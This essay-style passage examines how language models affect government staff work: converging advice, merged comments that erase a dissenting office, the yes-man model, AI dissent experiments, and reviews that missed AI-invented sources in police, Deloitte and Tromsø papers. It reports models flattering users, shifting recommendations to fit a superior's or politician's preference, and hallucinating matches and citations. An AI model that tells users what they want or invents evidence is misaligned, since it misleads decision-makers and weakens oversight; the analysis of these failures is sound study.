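They used simulations with 1,000 applicants to test the claim about combining information. An algorithm that averaged all the companies' estimates chose the best people. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and one ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse. Ballestero and colleagues illustrate the possible loss with an invented labour market in which half the applicants are highly productive. When two companies' AI agents look at different parts of the applications, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69%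 when both look at the same part.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of experimentation most seriously. People who share all their information may abandon a good option after a few unlucky results and never learn that it was good. Separate groups get different results, so at least one of them is more likely to keep trying the option. Suppose a lorry ban failed on one bridge because nobody enforced it. If every road authority's model draws on reports of that failure and recommends new bearings instead, nobody will find out whether an enforced ban works. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a little randomness, or a few people willing to take risks, is often enough to keep a shared system learning.

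Hedden and Raghavan's defence applies only partly to policy advice. Two companies can't hire the same person, so even companies with identical rankings end up trying different people. But forty road authorities can all replace their bearings. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this limit and give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They also expect competition to help, because a company can profit from applicants its rivals overlook, but a ministry has much less to gain from finding a neglected option.

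Combining separate judgements also requires people to form them first, which the authors admit may be impractical. Five officials could each write down their options for the bridge before anyone opens a model, then have a model merge the lists. This would keep much of what the five know, provided the merging didn't remove a view held by only one of them. If they each asked the same model for options instead, there would be little separate information to combine.

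### Evidence from real papers

No published study appears to have measured whether real policy papers, ministerial submissions or board papers have become more alike because of language models. The experiments above use essays, invented companies, comments that researchers generated and questions with known answers, and Burtch's programs, though real work, are not advice.

In the field evidence, the closest thing to staff work is financial analysts' reports. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) used 46,853 pairings of a report with a company it covered to compare reports that cited FactSet, a financial data service, with other reports before and after FactSet added an AI assistant in December 2023. The FactSet reports came to use 26% more distinct sources and cover 24% more topics. Forecasts became less accurate on average, mainly among analysts with heavy workloads. The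 researchers could see which reports cited FactSet but not which analysts had used the assistant.

These figures measure the breadth of each report, not how much reports differ from one another. If every analyst used to cover a different four topics and now covers the same twelve, each report is broader but the reports are more alike. Xue and colleagues' results are compatible with reports becoming more alike or more varied. *More Than Human* finds that AI-generated language became widespread in companies' earnings calls between 2015 and 2024 and was more positive in tone, but this also doesn't establish that different companies now say the same things.

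There is some evidence on whether AI makes decisions more alike. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by Xiaoxue He, uses 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study small investors. It concludes that AI turns individual mistakes, which would otherwise largely cancel out, into a risk that the whole market shares. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) seems to find the opposite. In its versions of classic experiments on herd behaviour, AI agents followed the crowd less than people do and relied more on their own information.

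The two results can both be right. An AI agent that ignores the crowd may still reach the same conclusion as thousands of other agents that reason the same way. Similarly, forty section heads who never read each other's papers can all get their options from one model.

PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* describes de Rooij and Biskjaer's review of research on creative work. They found preliminary signs that people's ideas stay more alike on new tasks after they stop using AI. If that also holds for officials, asking them to list options without AI would restore less variety than one might hope. But the finding may not carry over, because creative tasks reward originality more than staff work does.

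A ministry could check fairly cheaply whether its own papers have become more alike. It could choose a decision that comes up every year, such as what to do about worn bearings, and count the distinct options and arguments in papers from before and after its officials began using models. It would have to record which officials used a model and for what, because a new template or a new minister can also make papers more alike. To learn about errors, it would need to check several years later which bearings had failed.

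## What happens to dissent?

Suppose the section head in the bridge example reads the engineer's report and concludes that a lorry ban would work better than new bearings, but the director has already told colleagues that the bearings must be replaced. The section head can argue for the ban or write the paper the director expects. Arguing for the ban would be dissent, which means disagreeing with the prevailing view in a way the decision-maker can see. Complaining over lunch would not count, nor would an objection that a colleague deletes before the paper reaches the minister.

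### Why subordinates agree with the boss

Subordinates sometimes keep quiet out of fear or to flatter the boss, but Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that they can have good reason to conform even when the boss wants the truth. This can happen when nobody can check their work against the facts. Suppose a section head estimates how long a set of bearings will last. The true figure won't be known for years, so the director can only compare the estimate with a rougher one of their own. Rewarding a close match makes sense, because careful study brings the section head closer to the truth, and so on average closer to the director's estimate. But the section head can also get close by finding out what the director thinks.

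A simplified version of the model shows how strong this temptation is. The section head's study gives an estimate *S*, and remarks in the corridor suggest that the director's figure is *H*. If all the errors are independent, the report that will on average come closest to the director's figure is

*R* = *wH* + (1 − *w*)*S*, where *w* = (*s*² + *b*²) / (*s*² + *b*² + *h*²).

Here *s*, *b* and *h* are the typical errors of the study, the director's estimate and the hint the section head hears about that estimate. If *s* is one year, *b* is two years and *h* is one year, then *w* is 5/6. A section head whose study points to five years, and who has heard that the director thinks ten, will report about 9.2. A director who does think ten will see this as confirmation. If the section head had reported five, a director who weighted both estimates by their accuracy would have settled on six.

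The hint also removes nearly all the reward for studying the bearings. Without the hint, cutting the study's error from two years to one reduces the expected squared gap between the two estimates from 8 to 5, but with the hint it reduces it only from 0.89 to 0.83.

Prendergast concluded that firms may do better not to tie pay to such judgements, which protects honesty but weakens incentives to work. In the model, firms with this problem also make more decisions at the top.

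If the model explained everything, bosses would hide their opinions until they had the report. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that real bosses usually do the opposite. One explanation it offers is that bosses have bosses of their own, who may take a subordinate's disagreement with a manager as a sign that the manager is incompetent. On that account, a director who wants to look competent to the minister has a reason to make sure the section head knows in advance which answer the director wants.

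In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu argue that some subordinates defy instructions in order to appear able, since only they know how good their own information is. An objection can therefore be as self-interested as agreement. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the lasting problem is in government. Markets do provide some discipline, but a company can lose money for years before anyone traces the loss to a memo.

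Dissent can also disappear without any career motive. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, modelled an adviser who wants nearly the same things as the decision-maker, but gives no weight to what the decision-maker could gain by rejecting every proposal. The adviser then recommends options that look good at first sight, even when another option would be better for both of them. For example, a section head who expects the minister to find a lorry ban odd and spend the money on a different bridge may recommend new bearings just to get something done.

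### Making room for disagreement

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that presidents organise disagreement instead of waiting for it. Advisers with different views would argue their cases before the president, while a neutral official managed the debate. The official could strengthen a weak side or find someone to speak for an option nobody was defending. George thought this would work only if the president took part, there was enough time, and the advocates had roughly comparable information, skill and influence.

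In the bridge case, the regional office might favour a lorry ban but have no economist to cost it. A language model could help, since it can produce a first costing as readily for a small office as for a large one. But George's method also takes a lot of the minister's time, which a model can't supply.

American intelligence agencies preserve dissent with less effort by letting an agency that disagrees with a joint estimate record its own view, traditionally in a footnote. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that it saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons. Energy Department experts doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were meant for enriching uranium. Readers of the full estimate could see which agency disagreed and about what. The unclassified version left out the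 bureau's dissent and attributed the doubts about the tubes to unnamed specialists. Recording dissent in the full estimate did not oblige the writers of the shorter version to include it.

The State Department's Dissent Channel, which grew out of the conflicts over the Vietnam War, lets individual employees send a disagreement past their own superiors. A management bulletin of February 1971, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2023), allowed officers who could not agree with a report to submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), the Secretary of State's policy staff have two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 to send a substantive reply. That may be quick enough for a dispute about a long war, but it is too slow for a paper that a minister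 has to sign within the week.

Few people use the State Department's Dissent Channel. The department's retired files contain 404 messages from 1972 to 2017, or almost nine a year, according to The Foreign Service Journal. The department had about 25,000 foreign and civil service employees in 2017, so that average is roughly one message a year for every 2,800 of them. Some messages have many signatories, though, and nearly 1,000 people reportedly signed the one against President Trump's first travel ban.

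Most of the messages remain secret, so their effect is hard to judge. The Congressional Research Service concluded from the public ones that the messages may rarely affect policy. In 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in East Pakistan (now Bangladesh), and 20 colleagues urged the Nixon administration to act against what they called "selective genocide" there. The administration kept its policy and reassigned Blood to Washington. But some people credit a leaked 1992 message on Bosnia with helping to bring about the Dayton peace accords three years later.

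The Foreign Service Journal, published by the diplomats' professional association, gives a more favourable account. It reports that dissents often contribute to discussions already under way and can influence how leaders think about the same problem years later. Both accounts may be right, because a dissent can improve a later decision without reversing the one its author opposed.

The State Department's dissent channel still exists. The department mentions it on its careers website, and ten officers who used it to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, received one of the American Foreign Service Association's 2025 awards (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). But the department has given its diplomats new reasons not to object. In the evaluation cycles from 2025 to 2028, promotion boards assess officers' "fidelity", according to Fedweek's *'Fidelity' to Current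 Policies Now Part of Foreign Service Evaluations*. The criteria require officers to show that they align themselves and their teams "quickly and completely" with the administration's priorities, and that they resolve uncertainty "on the side of fidelity" to leadership (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2025).

A senior official defended this criterion to Fox News as a "commonsense change" for people who represent the country abroad. Diplomats do have to carry out policies they dislike, but Rohit Nepal, who represents State Department staff in the association, argued in a 2026 column that the criterion tells officers to suppress their expertise. The wording about uncertainty supports his concern, because officers' advice is most useful when the right course is unclear.

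An officer punished for dissenting may also find it harder to get a remedy. Heckman (2026) reports in *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members* that the administration recently limited the board's power to challenge removals and other penalties. No published count shows whether officers now send fewer dissents.

### One text from many comments

Language models can remove dissent at a much duller stage, when an official asks one to merge comments. In this invented case, three offices have commented on the draft bridge paper:

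| Office | Comment |
|---|---|
| Finance | We object to replacement until someone has costed a lorry ban. |
| Legal | We have no objection. Please correct the name of the Act in paragraph 4. |
| Regional office | We support action on the bearings. Local hauliers will want notice. |

An official asks the model to combine colleagues' comments into a short paragraph. It returns, "Colleagues broadly support action on the bearings, while noting the need to consider costs and engage with hauliers." Every part of that sentence has some basis in the comments, but it reduces finance's objection to a note about costs. The minister can't tell that finance refused to agree, or what would change its position.

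The request encouraged this result, because a short paragraph on everyone's views has to focus on what they share, and two of the three offices were content. Officials who merge comments by hand often write the same sort of sentence, sometimes on purpose, but they usually know that finance has objected, and finance may phone them if its objection disappears. An official who pastes thirty sets of comments into an AI tool and reads only the result may not know that anyone objected.

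*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models represent unusual opinions when summarising many opinions at once. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI was changing people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Models then summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question, and an evaluation program scored how well each summary represented each person's view, on a scale from 0 to 1.

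Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on the open question about AI. The differences are small, and some of the self-described minority held common views. One wrote only that more data on tariffs was needed.

The researchers also looked for opinions that were unusual in content. They used a program to map the opinions by meaning, then picked out those with the fewest close neighbours within each group of similar opinions. For example, one person thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha. Most models represented these opinions less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

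The evaluation program might explain some of it. The researchers had trained it on people's ratings of summaries, and its scores correlated with such ratings at about 0.48. It did much better than the general-purpose models they tried as judges, but it could still be marking down hesitant or odd opinions regardless of what the summary contains. The study also included no summaries written by people.

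A model that gives opinions space according to how common they are may summarize a public consultation reasonably well, since a fair summary can leave out a minor point raised by one person in 1,000. It may do poorly on a clearance file, because the minister needs to know if even one office in thirty writes that a proposal is illegal.

### Deciding before writing

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, propose working out what the sources collectively hold before a model writes the summary. They tested this on film reviews. A model first reduced each review to a list of judgements, such as "plot: positive" and "pacing: negative". A formula combined the lists, and a language model then turned the combined judgements into prose.

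The formula considers every possible set of judgements and measures how far each one lies from each reviewer's list. It selects the set with the smallest total distance,

*D* = *f*(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *dₙ*),

where *dᵢ* is the distance from reviewer *i* and *f* is a rule for combining the distances. When several sets tie, the method averages them.

The choice of *f*, the rule for combining distances, can determine whether the paper reflects a dissenting view. Suppose three offices each judge whether new bearings are urgent, affordable and better than a lorry ban. Two answer yes to all three questions, and finance answers no to all three. If *f* adds the distances, the best set of answers is three yeses, with a total distance of 3, and the paper leaves out finance's view. If *f* takes the largest distance instead, six mixed sets tie at 2. Averaging them gives an even split on every question, so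 the paper would describe opinion as divided.

A ministry might reasonably want either result, but someone has to choose the rule. When a chatbot gets an ordinary request, nobody knows which rule the model followed. Aghaebe and colleagues found that some strong models, including GPT-5, handled disagreement reasonably well while writing, but others did much worse. Combining the judgements before writing gave more consistent results across models.

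The method still leaves out details that matter in an options paper. "Affordable: mixed" doesn't show which office objected or why. Unlike a film critic's review, a legal objection can also amount to a veto. An official can get most of the benefit with a table that lists who objects, to what, why, and whether the drafter has resolved it. The model can then write the prose around the table, as long as the table goes to the minister unchanged. The US Army's old practice of reporting that a named officer "nonconcurred" is similar.

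### Models that agree with their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the views or wishes of its user. One cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

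Researchers measure sycophancy in several ways, and the results depend on what they count. *SycEval* (2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the models changed their answers to fit the challenge in 58% of cases. In 44% of all cases, the change corrected a mistake that an adviser who never yielded would have kept. In only 15% did a model change a right answer to a wrong one.

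Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied AI advice on personal matters in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The eleven AI models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep some of the flattery.

The models that gave way to examiners at the US Army War College, and those that dropped their caution about cause and effect in Okumura's business cases, were doing something closer to staff work. The 2025 figures come from models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may flatter less. But Okumura's test included models from 2026, and the fault there was subtler than flattery, because the models did the job the user had described.

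This matters when a drafter prompts a model with "The director favours replacement. Draft an options paper." The drafter may only want to save time, but in the yes-man formula the instruction is a hint with no error, so *h* is 0 and *w* is 1. If the model behaves like Prendergast's subordinate, its report will match the director's view whatever the engineer found. This doesn't require ambition, because the model's training has already rewarded agreement.

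An options paper gives the director very little information if the model that wrote it knew which option the director preferred. Suppose the director prefers replacement, which is as likely to be right as wrong. A model that doesn't know this preference recommends replacement 80% of the time when replacement is right and 20% when it is wrong, so a recommendation raises the director's confidence in it from 50% to 80%. If the model is told the preference, it recommends replacement 95% of the time when replacement is right and 80% when it is wrong. A recommendation then raises the director's confidence only to 54%, though the paper may be just as persuasive.

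Section heads also know what their directors want, and slant their papers accordingly. Few directors could test a section head for this, but an office can easily test a model. It can give the model the engineer's report three times, once with no stated preference, once saying the director favours replacement and once saying the director favours a lorry ban. If the recommendation follows the preference each time, the director should ignore it.

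### Can a model supply the dissent?

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested a model as a dissenter in a small hierarchy. They randomly divided 96 Koreans into 24 groups, each with three seniors and one junior. Each group had 20 minutes in an online chat to choose a new team leader or a contractor. The seniors' instructions favoured a safe option, and the junior's favoured a bold one. The seniors could also award the junior a bonus, so a junior who disagreed with them seemed to risk missing out on it.

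Every group did one task without AI and another with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument, usually a polite question, after every eighth message. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own so that nobody could tell whether an objection came from the junior or the machine. The seniors didn't know about this feature.

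| Juniors' average | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of safety in disagreeing (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling of being sidelined (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The counterarguments improved the juniors' mood. One junior said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. The relay, which was meant to protect juniors, made them feel less safe. They typed more with it but sent no more messages, and the increase in typing was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

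Interviews suggest that the relay failed partly because seniors gave less weight to objections from a machine. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored an ordinary counterargument from the AI, but when it relayed a junior's view, the junior had to watch three superiors ignore it and could not claim it. Juniors also had to wait up to eight messages for the AI to post, by which time the discussion might have moved on.

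About 80% of final decisions followed the seniors' preference, and the juniors were more satisfied without gaining much more influence. This result is hard to judge because neither option was correct, so following the seniors wasn't necessarily a mistake. Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, and they were playing a role for an evening with people they would never meet again. A section head has more to lose from open dissent, so an effective disguise would be more useful to them, but they would also be easier to identify. Rewording an objection won't do much to hide who made it if it is based on an engineer's report that only one person in the office has read.

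The seniors also noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's opinion. An adviser that changes sides to oppose whatever most people think has no position of its own, and research by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggests that this makes its dissent less useful. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues compared the effects of a sincere dissenter and a devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue the other side, on groups. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. In related work, hearing a devil's advocate tended to make people think of further arguments for the view they already held.

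Nemeth also found that sincere dissent can improve thinking even when the dissenter is wrong, because others re-examine the question instead of choosing a side. A model told to object is playing devil's advocate, and everyone knows it. Its advantage over a colleague in that role is that it won't be shunned for objecting. But on Nemeth's evidence, a director who reads the model's case for a lorry ban may mainly think of better reasons for new bearings.

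These studies concern discussion among people, and a written objection may work differently. If the model writes that traffic caused most of the wear and cites page 23 of the engineer's report, the director can check that page, so it hardly matters whether the objection is sincere. A question such as "Have we considered other options?" is much easier to dismiss. Models are therefore likely to be more useful for finding evidence that a paper leaves out than for expressing general disagreement. They could still raise the same few objections to every paper, because of the same narrowness that makes their ordinary arguments alike.

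Lee, Hwang and colleagues suggest making groups respond to the AI's counterarguments before they vote, for example with a short reply from each member. An office could require a named official to accept each objection or write a sentence explaining why not. An accepted objection becomes a colleague's sincere view, which the director may find harder to ignore than a machine's.

### People who can refuse

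A model's objection doesn't replace everything human staff can do to dissent. The Congressional Research Service lists four choices for a diplomat who dislikes an order: follow it, seek another post, use the Dissent Channel or resign. Three officers who sent dissents over the Iraq war also resigned. The war went ahead, but a leader, and often the public, learns from a resignation that somebody who knew the subject thought the matter serious enough to give up a career.

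An objection is informative partly because it is risky to make. Suppose that 20 of every 100 papers contain a serious flaw. Section heads who fear for their promotion object to 8 of those 20 and, by mistake, to 2 of the other 80. A paper they object to therefore has an 80% chance of being seriously flawed. A model instructed to always object will object to all 100, so the director can't learn whether a paper is flawed from the mere fact that the model objected.

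The section heads, however, stayed silent about 12 flawed papers. If the model's objections identify the real flaw in 9 of those 12, it has caught nine flaws that the section heads did not report. Its defenders point out that it has no career to protect. But someone has to read 100 objections to find the good ones, and after a month of weak ones the director may stop reading.

The person who writes the model's instructions can also stop it from raising objections. Moving Archer Blood out of East Pakistan took White House pressure, and people still discuss it, whereas deleting "list the strongest objections" from a prompt takes a second and may leave no trace the minister would see. A ministry that relies on a model for dissent would need to keep that instruction out of the director's control and record any change to it.

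Relying on models could also reduce the number of people in a position to refuse. If five officials with a model write the papers that twenty used to write, fifteen fewer people have read the evidence closely enough to object to what the ministry does with it. Most officials never use a dissent channel and few resign over policy, so this loss is easy to exaggerate. But quieter refusals are probably more common than formal ones, and they aren't included in counts of dissents. For example, a section head might tell the director that she won't write "will fail" because the report's wording is "may fail".

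A section head finds such refusals easier after forming a view before using the model. If the model drafts first, from a prompt that includes the director's preference, the section head has to challenge both a superior's view and a finished paper.

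## Why do AI errors get past several layers of review?

Clearance is supposed to catch mistakes before a paper reaches the decision-maker. In 2025 it failed in a British police force, an Australian government department and a Norwegian municipality. In each case, an AI model had hallucinated, presenting false statements or invented sources as fact. Staff passed these errors on, and outsiders exposed them.

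### A match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played Israel's Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham, with no visiting supporters in the stadium. Birmingham City Council was formally responsible for excluding them. It relied on its Safety Advisory Group, where the police, the council and others discuss safety at events. The parliamentary Home Affairs Committee's inquiry report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), found that advice from West Midlands Police was the main reason for the decision.

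One police paper stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United. No such match took place. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, so anyone who looked up the fixture could have found the mistake in a minute.

British police plan large events at three levels. A gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders each run a part of it. In a letter to the committee, Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, traced how the false match moved between them:

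| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September | The intelligence manager searched with Copilot for Maccabi's last match in Britain and emailed the results to the silver commander, who noted them in the operational plan |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager briefed the first gold meeting on them |
| 23 October | The match appeared in the force's written report for the Safety Advisory Group |

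The force had an intelligence structure that should have tested such claims. But Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that some of the report's material never passed through it. Cooke also found that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing the report, and that the silver commander apparently had approval from the top of the force.

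The explanation of the error went wrong in the same way. In December, when committee members asked about the match, Guildford blamed "social media scraping". In January, relying on a note on the subject, he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. By then other people in the force knew about Copilot, and one had told Cooke's inspectors. Guildford wrote that he learned about Copilot three days after the January hearing. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it but criticised his lack of curiosity.

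### How much the match mattered to the ban

The false match probably had almost no effect on the original decision. On 16 October, the advisory group chose to exclude the fans after spoken briefings from the police. Cooke reviewed recordings of those briefings and found no mention of the match. It reached the group in writing a week after the decision.

Commanders had known of the supposed match since September but still planned to admit Maccabi's supporters. They changed their minds after a video call with Dutch police on 1 October about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024. The Home Affairs Committee identifies the force's view of Amsterdam as the tipping point.

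The group did have the information about the match when it reconsidered the ban on 24 October and left it in place. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog, says the written report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans" (IOPC (2026)). Given the dates, that can only be true of the decision to keep the ban.

False claims about Amsterdam were more important. The police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river. Dutch police told the inspectors that the one person who went into a canal was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown in by pro-Palestinian demonstrators. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The committee says that a letter the gold commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the decision, contained AI-generated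 material.

People supplied false claims too. The report stated that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the Amsterdam match, but Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200. Guildford later called the 5,000 a "professional assumption". Police also told the group that they had consulted Jewish community organisations. They had spoken only to a national charity, whose representative had warned that he did not speak for local Jews.

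Cooke attributed the failure to confirmation bias, in which people accept evidence more readily when it supports what they already believe. The force also had grounds for concern, including intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves. Without Copilot, it might still have recommended a ban, but it would have had less to support its account of the visiting fans.

The advisory group did push back once, on 9 October, when its chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale". The police replied with the inaccurate letter. Asking for a stronger case without checking the sources behind it gave the police a reason to make bolder claims. The committee concluded that such groups are not equipped to challenge the evidence they receive.

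Guildford has since retired. In August 2026 the watchdog announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member, but it has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer. The force has barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). In its final report, the inspectorate recommends that chief constables set up robust checks on any intelligence product that AI helped to make.

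### Deloitte's footnotes

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the system it uses to penalise benefit claimants who miss appointments or other obligations. The report cost A$439,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter to the Department of Finance how the errors got in. The employment department had agreed that a GPT-based tool could analyse the system's computer code. Near the end, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and an in-house AI platform to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the footnotes, which it considered publishing tasks. The platform ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some of the resulting errors and missed others.

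Emails released by the department (DEWR, 2025) show that an official then sent Deloitte a list of twelve faults on 1 July. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. The official had tried the links, but the invented books and articles had none, so this check could not have found them. The department had until the end of the next day to send further comments.

Deloitte delivered the report on 4 July. In August a welfare academic told a journalist about problems with the references, and the journalist wrote to the department. According to the correspondence of Rishniw (2025), the deputy secretary in charge, the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. The report also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and used it to support a point about modular design, although the article argues against excessive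 conditions on benefits. A few days later the journalist pointed out that a quotation attributed to a judge in the court summary did not appear in the judge's orders.

When officials finally checked every reference, they could not find many of the sources. They also found ordinary mistakes, such as two authors' first names being swapped. Deloitte offered a real chapter by Crawford and two colleagues to replace one of the nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, and left the report's findings unchanged. If a source can be replaced without changing the claim, the writer probably did not base the claim on it.

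Deloitte's account of its checking also changed. In its September letter, the firm said that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and company policy. The following month its chief executive apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)). Rishniw demanded that Deloitte return the final payment of A$97,587.11, and complained that it had never told the department that AI had caused the errors. Deloitte had supplied a corrected report in September after a review under its chief risk officer, but the department had to replace that version too, in February 2026.

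This paper did lead to action. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) states that the department has taken immediate steps on the urgent matters the paper raised. The invented sources may not have made those steps wrong. According to the news story *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, even Rudge, an academic who criticised the report, hesitated to call all of it illegitimate, because its conclusions agree with other evidence.

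### Research for a decision already made

The Norwegian municipality of Tromsø proposed closing schools and nurseries in a report that cited nonexistent research. *Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026) describes how the local newspaper, iTromsø, broke the story in March 2025. Its journalists had built an AI tool to search thousands of pages of background documents. They later made a detector, which found generic AI language and no local analysis in central parts of the report, according to iTromsø (2025). Both accounts come from the newspaper itself.

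The municipality's chief executive admitted that staff had used AI on the evidence, and the director responsible for education left the post. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reports that the municipality halted the public consultation. The error therefore came to light before the municipality could adopt the proposal.

PwC, the consultancy that investigated, found no sign that the invented sources had affected the proposal's conclusion. The elected council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. This helps explain the error, because when politicians have already chosen a direction, officials may add supporting research that nobody needs to read, and fake sources can easily go unnoticed. But parents who answered the consultation would still have thought that research supported the closures.

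### The arithmetic of three reviewers

It seems unlikely that three people would all miss the same error. If each of *n* reviewers independently catches a share *c* of the errors, the share that gets through is

(1 − *c*)ⁿ.

The result depends heavily on how carefully each of them reads:

| Reviewers | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Three, each catching half | 12.5% |
| Three, one catching half and two catching a fifth | 32% |
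| Three, each catching a fifth | 51% |
| One, catching half | 50% |

Three relaxed reviewers are thus no better than one careful one, although the paper carries three sets of initials.

The 12.5% figure for three reviewers who each catch half of all errors is optimistic, because it assumes that they miss different things. Suppose that 60 of every 100 errors are visible on the page, such as a total that doesn't add up, and that the other 40 can be found only by opening a source. Each reviewer catches five-sixths of the visible errors but never opens a source, and so catches half of all errors. After three reviews, almost no visible errors remain but all 40 hidden ones do. About 40% of errors therefore get through instead of 12.5%, and a fourth reviewer of the same kind would make practically no difference.

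An invented source is one of the hidden errors, so an office would gain more by having one reviewer open the sources than by adding another signature. The reviewer doesn't need to open all of them. If a tenth of a report's references are invented, a reviewer who checks ten at random will find at least one fake about 65% of the time, and one who checks twenty will find one about 88% of the time.

### Why reviewers relax

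A reviewer who knows that others have read a paper has less reason to read it closely. Suppose one in five AI-written papers on bridge projects contains an invented source, and a finance official reads each paper after the director and the lawyer. If the official assumes that the director and the lawyer each catch half of the invented sources that reach them, he will put the chance that a paper still contains one at 5%. If they each catch only a fifth, the chance is nearly 13%. The director may also have read less carefully because two more people were going to read the paper.

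Experiments outside government have found this effect. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half believed a robot had inspected the boards first. Late in the task, when the robot had begun to miss defects, this group found 3.3 on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time looking, so the first group seems to have paid less attention rather than skipped the work.

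Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help when both people rely on the same machine. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared individuals with two-person crews in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction from the computer and to overlook a problem it had not reported.

Reviewers relax more easily when text is fluent, even though fluency is no longer a reliable sign of care. The false reference to a West Ham match included an exact date and the stage of a competition. People tend to include such details when they have looked something up, so readers are less likely to check it again.

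Senior reviewers also have other things to check. A director reads the bridge paper to see whether the minister will accept its tone and whether it fits government policy. A model can write a paper that passes both checks even when the evidence points the other way. In small tests for AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, researchers told a model which prominent German politician a paper was for. In one example, changing the politician from centre-left to centre-right reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported, although the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. This did not happen in every test, but when it does, each politician's staff would receive a paper that fits their politician's views and would see nothing to correct.

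### Do people trust a machine too much?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. AlgorithmWatch quotes a paper on policymaking that divides it into two kinds of error. An official may accept a machine's finding despite evidence against it, or may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A director makes the first error by leaving "will fail" in the bridge paper when the engineer's "may fail" is in the file, and the second by never asking about a lorry ban because the model's list didn't include one.

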